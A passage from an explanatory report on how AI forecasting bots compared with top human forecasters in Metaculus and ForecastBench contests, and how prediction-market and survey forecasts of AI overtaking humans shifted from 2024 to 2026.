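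The gap did not clearly narrow over the first four contests, then almost closed in less than a year. The summer result, which Wilson published on 1 December, is the closest so far but less precise than the spring one. The p-value of 0.935 shows only that the observed gap was tiny compared with the noise. The wider summer interval still allows a Pro lead of about six points, so the spring result is better evidence against a large lead.

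The Pros beat the bot team on 64% of the spring questions, according to Metaculus, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots averaged 3.47 on numerical questions, −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple choice. The samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions.

Individual rankings favour the Pros more than team comparisons do. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. By summer only four did, and six were in the top ten. The bot team can come close to the Pro team even when most Pros beat most bots, because pooling forecasts cancels some of the bots' errors. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots eventually lowers the team's score. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

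The individual ranking also adds up points, which penalises bots that miss questions. Preseen-Chestnut, from the forecasting company Preseen, came 15th in spring after answering 71 of the 99 questions. Its average score would have put it fifth, although an average over fewer questions depends more on luck.

### The 2026 Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which humans and bots compete on about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and a Preseen bot came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that LLMs could not compete with the best humans. He now thought they were close,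 but he compared such tournaments to exhibition matches. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

With so few questions, a Cup ranking depends heavily on luck. Astral Codex Ten noted that only two of the humans in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through summer, while Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. Participation also affects rankings. In spring, Metaculus's best plain-prompt bot came 33rd of 1,130, but it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so it was in the lower half of the regular participants.

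### Why ForecastBench and Metaculus can disagree

Much of the apparent contradiction between FRI and Metaculus in July 2026 came from a delay in publication. FRI was announcing likely parity, while bots had lost by 20 points in Metaculus's latest published contest, and Good Judgment cited Metaculus's record to dispute FRI's claim. Metaculus's spring contest had ended in a near-tie in April, but the result became public only on 2 September, when *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported it.

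FRI and Metaculus could rank humans and AI differently even with results from the same month, because their human forecasters, questions and access to market prices differ. FRI also reports the best score among many AI systems, so luck raises its top AI score more than it raises the score of Metaculus's bot team, which was chosen in advance.

ForecastBench and Metaculus also score mistakes differently. Suppose the AI gives an event a 1% chance, the humans give it 5%, and it happens. The AI's Brier score, the kind ForecastBench uses, is worse by 0.078, while its head-to-head score on Metaculus is −161. If the forecasts were 60% and 75% instead, the Brier gap would be slightly larger, at 0.098, but the head-to-head score would be only −22. A system that is occasionally far too confident can therefore score fairly well on ForecastBench and badly on Metaculus.

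All ten Pros ranked above Cassi's bot on the 99 questions that both it and they answered in spring. Cassi's May entry on ForecastBench then drew statistically level with the superforecaster median, and by 20 August its bot was fourth in the summer Cup. Cassi may have improved its system between spring and summer, but the different questions, human opponents and scoring rules could also explain much of the change.

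## What dates did Metaculus, Manifold and survey panels give, and how did they move?

Most forecasts made between late 2024 and mid-2026 had AI overtaking top human forecasters between 2028 and 2033, later than FRI's trend lines. Individual predictions ranged from 2026 to 2040. People were forecasting quite different outcomes, with some questions requiring only a single AI win and others requiring AI to be better than humans in general. Some figures come from so few people that one or two of them could shift the date by months.

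### Beating the Pros once

Forecasters were most confident on Metaculus' *Will any AI system beat a team of human pros*, which covers forecasting tournaments before 2030. They put the chance at 90% in June 2025, although the bots had trailed the Pros in every contest up to then. The forecast had risen to 98% by June 2026, with 174 forecasters, and was unchanged in July, with 207.

These figures are less bold than they look, because one AI victory is enough. Suppose there are ten more contests before 2030 and the bots have only a 20% chance of winning each. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one win is

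1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

A chance of about 32% per contest would raise the overall chance to 98%. Someone could therefore give 98% and still expect the Pros to win any particular contest. The wording also allows "any AI system", so one lucky bot among hundreds might be enough. Wilson reports that, through summer 2026, the bot team had not won.

### Being better than humans in general

Metaculus' question *When will an AI program be better than humans* (2021), about skill at making Metaculus forecasts, is much stricter. The forecaster who drew the three-point trend lines in June 2025 thought an AI would have to be essentially superhuman to meet the question's conditions.

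In December 2024, the median forecast from 166 Metaculus forecasters was August 2030, and the middle half of their probability ran from March 2026 to February 2040. They gave a 2.7% chance to a date after 2299. By March 2025 the median was 2031, with 172 forecasters, and in June it was March 2031. By June 2026 it was August 2032, with 185 forecasters, and Metaculus had annulled the question, so it will never have an official answer. Metaculus gave no reason on the question's page.

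The forecasters had, if anything, become slightly more optimistic, even though their median moved two years later, to August 2032, during a year and a half of rapid AI progress. In December 2024 they had put a 25% chance on AI getting there before 26 March 2026. Once that date passed without it, the median of their remaining probability was in about 2034 or 2035, depending on how one interpolates, so the passage of time alone would have moved the median past August 2032.

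### Two Metaculus questions with few forecasters

Metaculus (2024) also asks when an AI will be among the site's best forecasters, which requires a bot to reach the top ten on a specified leaderboard. In July 2025, the median answer from 17 forecasters was 11 February 2028. By September, it had moved 19 days earlier, to 23 January 2028, and there were still 17 forecasters. The shift may be small because nothing happened to change their minds, or because few of them revisited the question.

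The question that matches FRI's projection most closely is "When will LLMs beat superforecasters at ForecastBench?" In June 2026, its median on Metaculus was 9 February 2028, nine to eleven months later than FRI's latest trend dates. Some of that difference may come from the word "beat", since FRI's trend dates only require AI to match the human score. Only ten people had made forecasts, though, and any forecasts made before AI first matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May would not reflect that result.

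### Manifold's markets

Traders on Manifold bet play money, and a market's price serves as their joint estimate of a probability. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community* compares AI with the Metaculus community prediction, which combines the forecasts of the site's users. The community prediction is probably easier to beat than the hand-picked Pros. The price was 60% in April 2025, 58% in June, 47% in October and 51% in December. The number of traders rose only from 43 to 50 between April and December.

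Those prices reflect more than the chance that an AI would win by the end of 2025. If no AI had won by then, and no negative result had come out in the last three months of the year, the market's creator would settle it at their own degree of belief that an existing AI could win. The creator imagined one engineer spending four months fine-tuning a model and building a scaffold to beat the community's mean Brier score on all of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. By December, with only weeks left for an AI to win, the price was largely a guess about the creator's opinion.

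The Manifold market *By which years will AI be shown to have a better log loss* gives an idea of how much this rule mattered, because it has no such fallback. Somebody must demonstrate that AI is better. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. The test must use a representative sample of Metaculus questions that last up to a year and have at least 20 forecasters, and the AI may not see the community prediction.

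In November 2025, the market's 26 traders gave only a 7% chance of a demonstration by the end of that year. If the chance of an actual win in the other market was also 7%, its October price of 47% implies that traders expected the creator to settle on about 43%:

0.47 = 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.43

This is rough because it leaves out the chance of a negative result and the differences between the two tests. But it suggests that the fallback accounted for most of the 47%.

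The log-loss market also had prices for later years:

| Demonstration by the end of | Price, November 2025 | Implied chance of a first demonstration that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 19% | 12% |
| 2027 | 45% | 26% |
| 2028 | 61% | 16% |
| 2029 | 61% | 0% |
| 2030 | 63% | 2% |
| 2031 | 70% | 7% |

The price passes 50% around spring 2028. Together, the prices imply a 16% chance of a first demonstration in 2028, no chance in 2029 and a 7% chance in 2031. That pattern is hard to explain, and probably arose because too few people were trading to bring the prices into line with one another.

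Requiring a demonstration also pushes the date back, because a live test on questions that last up to a year can take a year to finish. The creator would, however, accept a test on past questions if the AI had no information from after the forecast date. One Manifold trader pointed out that Metaculus users will use AI themselves, so an AI might beat the community much later than it beats unaided humans.

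A third Manifold market was on whether an AI model would be more accurate than 95% of the site's users before 2026. In December 2025, with little time left, it had 77 traders and a price of 15%. The rule was a comparison on a "benchmark" selection of markets with objective outcomes, but it didn't specify which markets or how Manifold would measure accuracy. One commenter, unsure how to judge accuracy, used profit instead.

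### FRI's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy research, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In results published on 23 February 2026 and quoted by Good Judgment, the median date for AI to beat the superforecaster score on ForecastBench was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

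All three groups expected this later than November 2026, the date FRI's trend line had given a month earlier. One superforecaster argued that beating the human median was much harder than being competitive with it, and that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard". AI would need to be extremely well calibrated, avoid overconfidence, and handle many odd types of question.

FRI called superforecasters the group most "bullish" about automated forecasting. Good Judgment objected to the word because many people who gave early dates also thought an AI win on ForecastBench wouldn't mean much. They expected AI to benefit from data-heavy questions, repeated attempts and a human score fixed in 2024. So 2028 is best read as the superforecasters' forecast for the benchmark, not as the year they expected AI to become better than them at forecasting in general.

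### Individual predictions

On a podcast that Bastani and colleagues described in October 2025, the US election forecaster Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen disagreed about when AI would match top human forecasters. Silver expected it to take 10–15 years, which means about 2035 to 2040, and Cowen expected one or two years. Bastani and colleagues thought their trend line favoured Cowen. But ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, and they noted that superforecasters might keep an edge on more complex ones. If Silver meant a broader range of forecasting, AI matching superforecasters on ForecastBench would not settle the disagreement.

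The forecaster behind the June 2025 trend lines gave a median of mid-2026 for the best bots reaching superforecaster level, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2030. That was much earlier than the trend lines' dates of 2028 and 2034. The forecaster thought scaffolds would improve quickly as more people worked on them, and that AI would speed up AI research. But Metaculus had concluded from its early 2025 results that the underlying model mattered most and that scaffolds, such as prompting and other software, added only marginal gains.

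### Which moves followed results?

The table sets the forecasts beside results from about the same time. (Metaculus published some of its contest results months after the contests ended.)

| Date | Question or survey | People | Forecast | Results from around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | AI better than humans on Metaculus | 166 | August 2030 | Bots score −8.9 against Pros in Q4 2024 |
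| Mar 2025 | AI better than humans on Metaculus | 172 | 2031 | Bots score −17.7 in Q1 2025 |
| Apr 2025 | Pre-2026 AI beats Metaculus community | 43 | 60% | |
| Jun 2025 | AI better than humans on Metaculus | | March 2031 | Bots score −20.0 in Q2 2025 |
| Jun 2025 | AI beats Pros once before 2030 | | 90% | |
| Jun 2025 | Pre-2026 AI beats Metaculus community | | 58% | |
| Sep 2025 | AI among Metaculus's best forecasters | 17 | January 2028 | |
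| Oct 2025 | Pre-2026 AI beats Metaculus community | 48 | 47% | ForecastBench: best LLM 0.101, superforecasters 0.081 |
| Nov 2025 | AI shown to beat Metaculus community by end of 2028 | 26 | 61% | |
| Dec 2025 | Pre-2026 AI beats Metaculus community | 50 | 51% | |
| Dec 2025 | AI beats 95% of Manifold users before 2026 | 77 | 15% | |
| Feb 2026 | FRI panel: superforecasters, experts, public | | 2028, 2030, 2033 | Best AI trails superforecasters by 0.017 on ForecastBench |
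| Jun 2026 | AI better than humans on Metaculus (annulled) | 185 | August 2032 | AI matches superforecasters on dataset questions in May |
| Jun 2026 | LLMs beat superforecasters at ForecastBench | 10 | February 2028 | |
| Jul 2026 | AI beats Pros once before 2030 | 207 | 98% | FRI announces likely parity |

The question about beating the Pros once shows the clearest link between a forecast and a result. Metaculus forecasters listed the bots' strong performance in a recent Metaculus Cup among the main reasons to expect an AI win. They could not have been responding to the near-tie in the spring contest against the Pros, because Wilson did not publish that result until September.

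On Manifold, the fall from 58% to 47% came after the bots' heavy loss in the first quarter of 2025, but it's not clear that the loss caused it. There was also less time left for an AI to win before 2026. Some of the news favored AI, and one trader bought "yes" shares because a bot from the forecasting company Mantic had come close to the community forecast in a Metaculus tournament.

A single purchase, rather than any new result, might explain most of the recovery to 51% by December. Only about 780 units of play money changed hands in those two months, and one commenter had bought 500 units' worth of "yes".

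In 2025, De Neufville doubted that LLMs were the right tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights near the frontiers of human knowledge. By August 2026, they were solving important open problems in mathematics, and he dropped that objection.
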